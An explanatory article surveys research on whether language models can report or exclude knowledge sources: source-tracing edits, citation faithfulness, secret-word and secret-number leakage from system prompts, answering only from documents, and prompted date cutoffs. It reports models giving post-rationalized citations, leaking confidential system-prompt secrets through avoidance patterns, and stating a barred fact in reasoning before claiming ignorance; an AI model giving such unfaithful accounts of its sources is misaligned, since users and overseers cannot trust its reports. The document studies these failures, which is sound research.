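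The visible question and answer were identical in both runs, and the recipient's document never changed. The reports must therefore depend on something in the cached entries, which the researchers call a source trace. They went on to look for a part of it that facts have in common, using the two smaller models:

d = average of (values after a supporting document − values after an irrelevant document)

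new value = old value ± α × d

Here α sets the strength of the edit, and the researchers calculated a separate d for each layer, and for the question and the answer. They calculated d from some kinds of fact and tested it on others. For example, they might calculate it from capitals and chemical symbols, then test it on painters. At α = 3, adding or subtracting d reversed between 98.9% and 100% of the reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

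Reversing a model's report after it has answered does not show that the report is connected to how the model chose its answer. To test for a connection, Afendulev and colleagues made the same edit while the model was reading the question and answering. The document named Tokyo, so "Tokyo" meant the answer came from the document and "Paris" meant it came from memory. The instructions always favoured the source that the edit pushed against. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the other source.

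| Direction of the edit | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the document to memory | 71% | 51% | 2–4% |
| From memory to the document | 85% | 73% | 3–24% |

The edit that changes the report therefore also changes which source the model uses, though less reliably. This could be because the reports are grounded in the process of answering, but it could also be because d mainly represents the presence of a relevant document. Such a signal could make the model more likely to use the document and, separately, more likely to say that it had.

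Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the trace records that a document was available or that the model used it. The difference matters in the first row of their design, where a model that reads that Paris is the capital of France and answers "Paris" is supposed to report "context". The researchers chose questions the model could already answer without help, so it would have said "Paris" anyway. The document therefore made no difference by the standard of full compliance, which depends on what the answer would have been without the source.

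The trace's location is only weak evidence of what it records. In three of the four models, copying only the question's entries changed at least 75% of the reports, while copying only the answer's entries changed at most 3%. The trace in these models is mostly in place before the answer begins, so it could well record what the model had read. However, the question's entries include the last tokens before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first word, so the trace could also record the choice of source.

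In a further check, the researchers used the same document twice and changed only the instructions, telling the model either to follow the document or to prefer its own knowledge. They kept only the facts for which the answer and the report both changed as expected, and the report stayed at "knowledge" when the document was irrelevant. These were 48.4% of the facts for the OLMo model and 77.9% for the Qwen model. On these facts, the report followed the source of the answer, but the model could have based its report on the instructions, or on the answer itself, since "Tokyo" could hardly have come from memory.

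The 100% figure measures how often a transplant changed the report, not how accurate the reports were. It covers only runs in which the original answer and report were the expected ones. Usually 92% or more of runs met this condition, so the models gave the expected label most of the time on this simple task. The experiment does not show how accurate they would be with several long documents that partly agree with what they know.

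Even a perfectly accurate report of this kind would be of limited use to the teacher who wants an explanation without the textbook, because "knowledge" doesn't identify a training document. It would be the correct report both for the ridge's spreading rate, which only the textbook contains, and for the year of the voyage, which forty documents contain. The method also has no obvious extension to training documents. When the model processes a document in the context, it stores entries for that document in the cache, and the document changes the entries for the text that follows. The model processed the textbook months earlier, during training, so the cache has no entries for it.

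### Telling its own words from supplied ones

A model might also need to say whether a piece of text came from the user or from its own earlier output. Psychologists call the human version of this ability reality monitoring, which means remembering whether you saw something or only imagined it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a standard test of it for six open models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families. On some trials the model received a pair of related words and had to copy the second. On others it received only the first word and had to supply the second. The researchers then asked the model whether the second word was external or internal.

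When asked immediately, all six models identified their own words every time. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from about 48%, no better than guessing, to 100%. The low scores were partly because models sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one, which left no clear answer to whether the word was supplied or their own.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Average accuracy fell to 47.6% for their own words and 66.4% for supplied words. For most models, the higher accuracy on supplied words largely reflected a habit of answering "external" rather than an ability to recognise those words. Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. A measure called d′ separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one answer.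 It is zero when a model answers "internal" equally often for both kinds of word. Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most of the models. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which could clearly tell the sources apart, with a d′ of about 2 with 10 pairs.

Telling the models after each answer whether they were right did not solve the problem. Average accuracy rose from 38.5% to 56.7% for their own words but fell from 76.3% to 56.5% for supplied words. The smallest Gemma model began to give systematically reversed answers. After the delay, the models' stated confidence did not predict whether an individual answer was right.

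These failures are surprising because the words were part of the same conversation, and the model could in principle have looked back to see who wrote them. Some conversations may have outgrown the available context, whose length Ranjan and colleagues left at the software's default setting. The earliest pairs would then have dropped out. The models are also well behind the current best. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a model that reports a source correctly just after answering will still do so twenty exchanges later.

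### Citations that the model relied on

Models most often report a source by citing it. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they retrieve documents that seem relevant to a question, put them in the model's context, and have the model cite them in its answer. A reader can check whether a cited document supports a claim, but this does not establish that the model got the claim from that document.

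Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate these two properties. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the document was in the model's context and causally affected the statement. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. If the model took the answer from its weights and then looked for a passage that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The answer and the citation look exactly the same in both cases. (Models that developers have trained to cite their pretraining data raise the same problem.)

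The researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere designed for answering from retrieved documents. The model first answered real questions from five retrieved documents, with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin" for a question about the largest penguin, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. Those two words alone don't show which penguin is the largest, so if the model now cited that document for the statement, it was probably matching words.

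Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, with four sets of questions. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

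| Document that received the phrase | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated document | 12% | 2–11% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% | 3–15% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% | 11–20% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the model cited the altered document for the statement. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the new answer repeated the original statement, which happened 63% to 70% of the time, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If Wallat and colleagues had also counted every case and treated the missing ones as failures to cite, their 57% would have been between 36% and 40%, so the difference in counting explains only part of the gap. The way Command R+ produces citations may explain some of the rest. It follows a fixed order, choosing the documents to cite, writing an answer without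 citations, and then writing the answer again with citations, which comes close to building in the habit that the test is meant to detect.

Khan and Bhuyan also subtracted how often the model would have cited the altered document without the planted phrase. For a relevant document that the model had not cited, this rate is zero. Removing the phrase restores the original text, and the model gives the original answer again because it always chose its most probable next token. The subtraction matters more for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer. Without the phrase, these documents are cited somewhere in the answer 100% of the time, since the researchers picked documents that the model was already citing. With the phrase, they are cited somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time, so this high rate is not evidence that the phrase attracts citations. The figures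 in the table avoid this error by counting only citations attached to the original statement.

The rate also varied with the material. When a document was relevant but uncited, Qwen2.5-7B followed the planted phrase in 9% to 15% of cases on questions about Wikipedia articles, but in 2.9% on questions about other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan could not say whether the kind of text or the longer answers caused the difference.

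They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully, and one was worse by 3 percentage points on the web pages. The experiment could detect a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also used fixed documents, although the agents had learned to search for their own. Still, the result makes sense, because the reward for a correct answer is the same whichever document the model cites.

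All these figures may have an innocent explanation. Once the researchers have added the words to a document, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words really are there. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied. The test also shows only that a citation can move when the wording moves, not where the answer came from. The model may have drawn its answer from the article about Ledger and then misplaced the citation. A citation that stays put may also have been unfaithful from the start.

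In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and copied activations between the runs to find which ones affected the citation. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", an important signal was in the word "Uganda". When the document also mentioned Uganda, an early layer marked the name, and the mark carried over to the same name in the question. Changing the activation at that one word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation at the answer itself was not among the most decisive, though one might expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

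They also amplified the components they had found by 20%, and the model then added over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. However, the evidence comes from one small model and short factual questions. Even if citing is a separate process, it could still give the right citation most of the time.

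A match between names might also explain some of the results in *Context or Knowledge*. The document mentioned the subject of the question, such as France, whenever the expected report was "context", and was about something else whenever it was "knowledge". The source trace could therefore partly record that a name in the question had already appeared. It cannot be only that, because in the check with changed instructions the document mentioned France both times and the reports still differed. Nobody has tested whether the two mechanisms are the same, and the experiments used different models.

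If a document is in the context, a user can test whether the model relies on it without asking the model to report its source. Wallat and colleagues point out that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the document should change the answer or how the model reaches it. A student who has pasted in lecture notes could change the year of the voyage and ask again. If the model gives the new year, it is relying on the notes, at least when they contradict what it knows. If it gives the old year, it is probably using its parametric knowledge. To run the same test on the textbook, the student would have to change the year in the training data and retrain the model.

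## Can a model leave out information when it knows exactly what to leave out?

A model that lets something from the textbook into its answer may have failed to recognise where it came from. Researchers can remove that difficulty by putting a single word in the model's context and telling the model to keep that word out of its writing. If the word still influences the text, failure to recognise the source cannot be the only obstacle to full compliance.

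This test also takes little compute, because the researchers can run the same model without the word and compare the results, without retraining it. The test is harder than the teacher's request in one respect, because the prompt contains the barred word, while a request to leave out the textbook does not include the ridge's spreading rate.

### A secret word in a story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models one of 15 secret words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice". They put the word in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and told the model not to mention it, refer to it or hint at it. They then asked the model for a short story on any subject.

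None of the stories contained the secret word. But when the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a bow. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

To measure this leakage, Holtzman and West had the same model read the stories and guess the secret word. In one test, it had up to 20 attempts to name the word. In the other, it saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. Fifteen stories make 105 pairs, and testing each pair with both words and in both orders gave 420 comparisons per model. The order mattered because some models tended to pick whichever story came first.

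| Model | Right story, after "don't reveal" | Right story, after "avoid related themes" | Exact word named, after "don't reveal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 3% |

Five of the seven models clearly leaked under the plain instruction. Holtzman and West count GPT-5.4 and Gemini as leaking too, because scores reliably below 50% also carry information. Their reasoning is less convincing for scores this close to 50%, because the 420 comparisons reuse the same 15 stories and a few odd stories can move the total. When DeepSeek read GPT-5.4's stories, it scored exactly 50%.

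Asking the models to keep the word secret helped most of them hide it. When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for Llama 4, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. Asking for secrecy lowered that rate by 20 to 27 points for the first three and by far more for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the guesser was right 78% of the time with or without the request.

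Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no detectable leakage, but one with 70 billion reached 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, leakage rose from 59% at 4 billion weights to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep track of the system prompt better over a long text and can write a wider variety of stories. When two settings are about equally attractive, a secret word can determine which one the model chooses.

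If that is right, a text with fewer choices should leak less, and the results for other kinds of writing mostly agree:

| Model | Stories | Long jokes | Five-paragraph essays | Short jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 57% | 71% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 60% | 53% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 70% | 51% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 72% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 43% | 50% | 50% |

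The short jokes hid the secret because the models kept telling the same ones. Opus told a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so nobody could tell those secrets apart. Without a secret, however, it always told a different joke, about a library. The prompt with a secret had therefore changed the output for those 11 words, even though the output did not reveal which word it was. A model can keep a secret perfectly and still fall short of full compliance, which requires the joke it would have told anyway. (The two prompts differed in other wording as well, so the secret itself may not have caused the change.)

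### How avoidance gives the secret away

Holtzman and West also tried a stronger instruction to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices associated with the secret. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and then drives at over ninety. The guessers then named the exact word in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45.

In the comparison test, though, most scores fell far below 50%, because the guesser picked the story that seemed closer to patience, and the story hiding patience was usually the other one. Someone who knew this could reverse each choice. For GPT-5.4, that would turn a score of 9% into 91%, which is higher than the 79% that the best guesser in the table scored under the plain instruction.

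A reader has to know that the writer was avoiding something, and even that may not be enough. When Holtzman and West told the guessers to look for conspicuous absences, the score rose to 60% for Opus and 70% for Grok, but stayed below 50% for the other four models tested this way.

A guesser can use the absence of a word as a clue to the secret. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin" and "copper", but it set the story for "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. Before the guesser reads a story, the chance that its secret is "lighthouse" is 1 in 15. Taking the lower count, five stories lack a lighthouse, and one of those has "lighthouse" as its secret. If the guesser knows Sonnet's habit and finds no lighthouse in the story, the chance therefore rises to 1 in 5.

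More stories written with the same secret would strengthen the inference. If each of the other 14 secrets produces a lighthouse story 10 times in 14, independently each time, and the secret "lighthouse" never does, then:

odds after n stories without a lighthouse = (1/14) × (14/4)ⁿ

The chance that the secret is "lighthouse" is then 20% after one story, 47% after two and 75% after three, even if none of the stories contains a hint.

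Models also leak numbers they have been told to keep secret. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, told eight commercial models to protect a secret number and then gave them harmless tasks. All the models refused to state the number when asked, but programs trained on each model's outputs recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers attribute this to the models systematically avoiding the secret number. Models that avoided it more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. For Opus, the programs got 5% of the digits right after a one-line request for secrecy, which is no better than guessing, and 64% after a long confidentiality policy.

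As with the ridge's spreading rate, a model can comply fully and still sometimes produce the barred item. Without a secret, it would sometimes write about lighthouses or give the number 42, and to comply it has to keep doing so at the same rate.

Distracting the model works somewhat better than telling it to try harder. Holtzman and West named a second word and told the model to focus on that instead. For Llama 4, the score for the real secret fell to 51%. But the guesser could identify the second word 71% of the time, so the story still wasn't the one Llama would otherwise have written.

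### Told not to think about aquariums

These experiments leave open whether a model can reduce its internal use of a concept or can only keep the word out of its text. Lindsey, whose injection experiments tested whether Claude models could detect a planted concept, also tested whether they could control one. The prompt asked the model to write out a given sentence and, while doing so, either to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" or not to think about it. For each token of the sentence, Lindsey measured how closely the activations matched the concept:

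similarity = (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

Here a is the list of activations at that token and c is the representation of the concept, obtained as in the injection experiments. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. As a baseline, Lindsey also calculated the similarity for other words unrelated to the task.

Every model represented the concept more strongly after "think about" than after "don't think about", but in most models the representation was above the baseline after both. In Opus 4.1 the representation typically had sharp peaks at some tokens, and it faded to the baseline by the last layer. In the older Claude 3 models it was still present in the last layer, where it could affect the next word directly.

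The gap between the two instructions shows that the model has some control. A promise of reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Sentences that mentioned the word without directing the model, such as a remark that the user doesn't often think about aquariums, produced a much smaller gap or none.

The trace of a concept that remains after "don't think about" is harder to interpret. The baseline used words that the prompt had not mentioned, so the trace could come from reading the word "aquariums" rather than from a failure to suppress it. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) describes later work in which telling a model not to think about a concept left the concept no more detectable than if the prompt had never mentioned it. Suppression does not always succeed, however. *Verbalizable Representations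 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method for listing the words that a model's activations incline it to produce, and reports that "damn" appeared on the list when a model failed to suppress a thought.

A model copying a sentence also has nothing to decide, so a lingering concept has little chance to affect the text. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B more freedom by asking it to describe a scene, such as the Arctic, without mentioning a concept that belongs there, such as a white bear. Probes could still detect the concept in the activations, less strongly than when the prompt asked for it but much more strongly than when the prompt left it out. Much of this signal may again come from the model reading the instruction. The descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden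 concept than descriptions written without that instruction, by 0.012 on a similarity scale (d = 0.23, a small effect). This influence is much weaker than in the secret-word stories, perhaps because the scene already determined most of the content.

### Answering only from supplied documents

A model told to answer only from supplied documents also does not need to know where its knowledge came from. It does not have to know whether it learned the year of the voyage from the textbook or from lecture notes, because the instruction rules out both unless they are in its context. Taken literally, the instruction would also rule out the model's knowledge of English, but a model trained on nothing could not read the documents. The person presumably wants the model to use its general abilities but take its facts from the documents, so no trained reference model fits the request exactly.

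Researchers therefore usually test the instruction by putting a false statement in a document and checking whether the model repeats it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 systems in *RAG-Stress*. They first found questions that each system answered correctly without documents. They then changed one statement in a supporting passage to point to a wrong answer, for example by replacing the video game Tomb Raider with Uncharted. One of two instructions told the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the other let it overrule them. The table shows how often systems replaced a correct answer to a trivia question with the altered one, averaged over different positions of the false statement.

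| Systems | Documents come first | Own knowledge may overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 | 22% | 10% |
| Four open models with 7–9 billion weights | 37% | 25% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48% | 38% |

The stricter instruction made a difference in every group, but the commercial models still gave the document's answer only about a fifth of the time. The other 78% of cases can't all be counted as answers from memory, because some answers hedged or named both possibilities, and people who checked a sample of the altered passages found defects in about 12% of them, such as weak support for the false answer.

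Other tests have found that models follow a document much more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single passage 94% to 100% of the time, even on facts they were likely to know well. The passage's consistency may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues changed only one statement, so the surrounding text could still point to the original answer.

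Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, provide some evidence for this explanation. They collected false passages that three small models had not followed, and added one of ten instructions, such as "only use the context" or "ignore what you know". When the passages asserted the false fact throughout, the best instruction for each model got it to follow them 69% to 99% of the time. When the passages were web text with only one mention changed, the range was 39% to 74%.

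The wording of the instruction also mattered. On the consistent passages, the worst instruction succeeded between 40% and 66% of the time, and a wording that worked well on one model could be the worst on another. For example, after being told to "ignore what you know", Mistral-7B answered that Paris is in Asia when it had to reply in one word, but in Europe when it could write more. These success rates would be higher on ordinary passages, because Dinh Ho and colleagues kept only those that the models had resisted. They also chose the best instruction after seeing the results, which a user cannot do.

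When a model repeats a false statement from a document, the document has outweighed the model's parametric knowledge on that point. The model may still fill gaps from memory when the documents do not contain the answer, which is probably the more common problem for someone who wants a summary of a file. Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models Track*, where they simulated more than a thousand specialist models by giving one model different document collections. They told it to answer only from the retrieved documents, and it sometimes replied that it had found no result. They did not consider the instruction reliable enough, so they also filtered one large set of questions, keeping only those for which the document meaningfully changed the model's answer.

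Search agents, which look for information over many steps, can use what they already know before they read anything. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested them on BrowseComp, a set of questions designed to require long web searches. Without any tools, one model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. In a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, more than half of the agents' search queries used information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

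The researchers conclude that the agents often search to confirm an answer they have already guessed from memory. For example, an agent may guess that the answer is a certain film, search for that film, and cite the page it finds. The citation is correct and the log shows a real search, but the agent might never have found the page without the guess.

Another result complicates this conclusion. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, the average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% with no search. Agents that trusted their memory would have kept most of the 26.1%. The real agents' knowledge evidently shaped where they looked, but they often abandoned a correct guess when they could not confirm it. The researchers had not told the agents to ignore what they knew, so the experiment shows their ordinary behaviour rather than disobedience.

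To measure search without this advantage, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on these questions. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for both sets. Like Kanoulas and colleagues, the researchers dealt with prior knowledge by choosing questions that models could not answer from memory.

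### Jurors and inadmissible evidence

Judges give jurors a similar instruction when they tell them to disregard something they have just heard. Psychologists use mock trials to test whether this works. One group reads a case without the disputed evidence, another reads it with the evidence admitted, and a third reads it with the evidence and a ruling to ignore that evidence. The first group serves as the reference model, so if the instruction works, the third group should convict as often as the first.

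Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 such studies with a total of 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it supported, and that telling jurors to ignore it did not necessarily remove the effect. Jurors were more likely to comply when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

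*Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997) shows how much the explanation can matter. The disputed evidence in its experiment was a wiretapped confession to murder.

| What mock jurors read | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No confession | 24% |
| Confession, admitted | 79% |
| Confession, excluded because the tape was barely audible | 24% |
| Confession, excluded because the police obtained it illegally | 55% |

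The jurors could evidently set the confession aside, because they did so when they had reason to think it unreliable. When the objection was to how the police had obtained it, many seem to have used it because they believed it was true and wanted the right verdict, so their failure was at least partly a choice. Nothing in the secret-word experiments suggests a similar motive, since a story about a violin is no more accurate than one about a bakery. A model that corrects a false document is more like the jurors, because developers generally train models to give true answers.

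Jurors also have an easier task than a model that must leave out the textbook, because they hear one item of evidence at a known moment and the judge identifies it. A fairer comparison would be asking a juror to disregard whatever they learned from one schoolbook twenty years ago.

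## Can a model be told to forget everything after a date?

A juror would probably find it easier to disregard everything after a certain date than everything from one schoolbook, because people can roughly date many of their memories. Much of what a language model learns can also be dated. An article about an election usually gives the year, and so do later articles that mention the result, but few of those later articles name the document that first reported it. A model prompted to ignore everything after a date can therefore often tell what to leave out from the content alone, without knowing where it came from.

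This works less well when a document appeared after the cutoff but describes something earlier. Economic statistics are a common case, because governments revise them. A past forecaster had only the first estimate of last quarter's growth, so a model that imitates this forecaster has to separate that estimate from later revisions. In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for the first published estimates of US growth. Its answers resembled a blend of about two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure. Crane and colleagues point out that much training text has no clear date, so the model cannot always identify which version of a figure the text refers to.

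### Testing forecasters on the past

The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain that this can take months or years, so researchers usually run a backtest instead. They choose a past date, give the forecaster only what people knew then, and ask about events that have since happened. Investors test trading strategies this way, and economists would like to use models to simulate the forecasters of an earlier period. The results are unreliable in all of these cases if the model learned the outcomes in training.

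Researchers can avoid the problem by asking only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. But *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, which leaves the fewest usable questions for the models people most want to test. Comparing several models requires questions about events after all of their cutoffs. Developers can also train a model only on text from before the chosen date, as *DatedGPT* (2026) and several projects described in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) did, but such models are much smaller than the leading ones.

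Giving the model an instruction takes almost no effort by comparison. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a model manages an investment in a single stock. The prompt contains financial data up to a certain day and the instruction "do not use any knowledge about events after" that day.

A prompted cutoff is also easier to study than most exclusion instructions. Checking whether a model has left out the textbook on seafloor spreading would require training a reference model without the book. For a prompted cutoff, researchers can use events after the model's training cutoff as a rough substitute, because the model has had no chance to learn their outcomes. Li and colleagues call this true ignorance. They call it simulated ignorance when a model has probably learned the outcome but is prompted to ignore it.

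Even a model that had forgotten the outcome could have an advantage over a forecaster in the past, because it may know that it is taking a backtest. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher uses this question in a 2025 backtest, the answer must already be known. It has to be no, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that this kind of reasoning could answer at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset without any forecasting.

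### Facts, words and consequences

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested prompted cutoffs on three kinds of question. The researchers told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B that their memory ended on the last day of a certain year, and to assume they had learned nothing after that. The table gives the average share of questions on which this worked.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer with full knowledge | Answer expected under the cutoff | Average success |
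|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that changed | Is Bitcoin legal tender in El Salvador? (cutoff 2021) | Yes | No | 82.5% |
| A word that changed its meaning | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff about 2010) | A video platform | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | In what year were the Tokyo Olympics? (cutoff 2018) | 2021 | 2020 | 19.2% |

The Olympics question is harder than the El Salvador one because the model has to work out what people in 2018 expected, as well as discard everything after that year. The organisers had planned the Games for 2020 and postponed them to 2021 because of Covid-19, but the question mentions neither the pandemic nor the postponement. Both possible answers are years after the cutoff. For El Salvador, the model only has to notice that the country adopted Bitcoin in 2021 and say no.

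The researchers counted a success whenever the instruction changed the model's answer, but if a question has more than two options, the changed answer can still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reused the questions about consequences with four options each, and measured both how often the answer changed and how often it was the expected one. With the basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 56.7% of the questions but gave the expected answer on only 50.5%.

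In the original experiment, the same model changed its answer on only 14.4% of these questions, with the same instruction. Asai and colleagues dropped questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, and the two studies seem to have presented the options differently, but neither change obviously explains a fourfold difference. On the questions about facts, GPT-4o scored 64.7% in the later study, down from 85.5% in the original. The 19.2% is therefore more reliable as evidence that consequences are harder than facts than as an estimate of how often a model will fail on them.

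Some of the expected answers also differ from those a model would probably give if it truly lacked the later knowledge. One question is about when YouTube launched its Partner Program, and the model's memory is supposed to end in 2004, before YouTube existed. The options are three different years and "never launched", which counts as correct. A model with no knowledge of YouTube would have no particular reason to choose "never launched", since the question implies that the program did launch. Another question is about who hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, with a memory that ends in 2009. The expected answer is Morocco, the original host, which Equatorial Guinea later replaced. But African football's governing body chose Morocco only in January 2011, so a model can give this answer reliably only by using knowledge that the instruction bars.

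### Restating the cutoff before answering

Asai and colleagues tried to improve the basic instruction by adding short steps before the answer. In one version, the model first states its cutoff in a separate sentence. In another, it first recalls a relevant fact from before the cutoff and its year. They compared these versions with the common request to think step by step. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

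| Addition to the basic instruction | Expected answer on questions about consequences | Success on historical events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 72.0% |
| Think step by step | 32.6% | 82.2% |
| Recall a dated fact | 43.6% | 78.2% |
| Restate the cutoff | 53.2% | 81.6% |
| Restate the cutoff, then recall a dated fact | 58.6% | 89.5% |

The last column comes from a new test with 900 wars, battles and other events from the 13th century onwards. The researchers kept only events that Llama could date correctly, so it could not pass just because it didn't know about an event. They set the cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. With the basic instruction, the success rate was lowest, at 67.3%, when the cutoff was the year of the event.

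However, the right answer in all these runs was no, because every event came after the end of the model's supposed memory. Asai and colleagues report no matching runs with events from before the cutoff, for which the answer would be yes. Their additions may therefore have made Llama better at separating barred events from permitted ones, or just more likely to answer no. The gains on questions about consequences do not have this weakness. The combined version also helped the other two models on those questions, raising GPT-4o from 50.5% to 66.4% and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 61.6% to 70.2%.

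Thinking step by step halved GPT-4o's success rate on questions about consequences, from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning leads a model to recall and use relevant facts from after the cutoff. On the YouTube question, for example, one model's reasoning included the company's founding in 2005 and the launch of its program in 2007, but not the 2004 cutoff it was supposed to follow. The model then chose 2007.

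A model can also break the instruction in its reasoning while following it in its answer. Asked about El Salvador with a cutoff in 2021, one model wrote that the country's legislature had voted in June 2021 to make Bitcoin legal tender. It then wrote that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered no. This counts as a success on the test, although the model had stated the barred fact. Asai and colleagues warn that their prompts can reduce leakage but cannot guarantee true forgetting.

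### Simulated and true ignorance

Probability forecasts can reveal leakage that is too small to change a yes-or-no answer. Li and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the outcomes of the other 276 became known only after the latest cutoff. Each model answered the questions with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023.

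They measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives to "yes", and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a model is asked for the probability that a candidate will win an election, and the candidate did win. The model gives 0.9 with no instruction and 0.8 when instructed to ignore everything after the cutoff. If it had been trained without the result, it would have given 0.6.

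| Condition | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Simulated ignorance | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| True ignorance | 0.6 | 0.16 |

share of the gap closed = (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.16 − 0.01) = 20%

The instruction moved the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, a third of the way to 0.6. Because the Brier score squares the error, this closed only a fifth of the gap in Brier scores, and the remaining 80% is leakage.

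In practice, nobody can observe the 0.6, so Li and colleagues used the average score on the 276 later questions instead. By this measure, the instruction closed 48% of the gap across the nine models.

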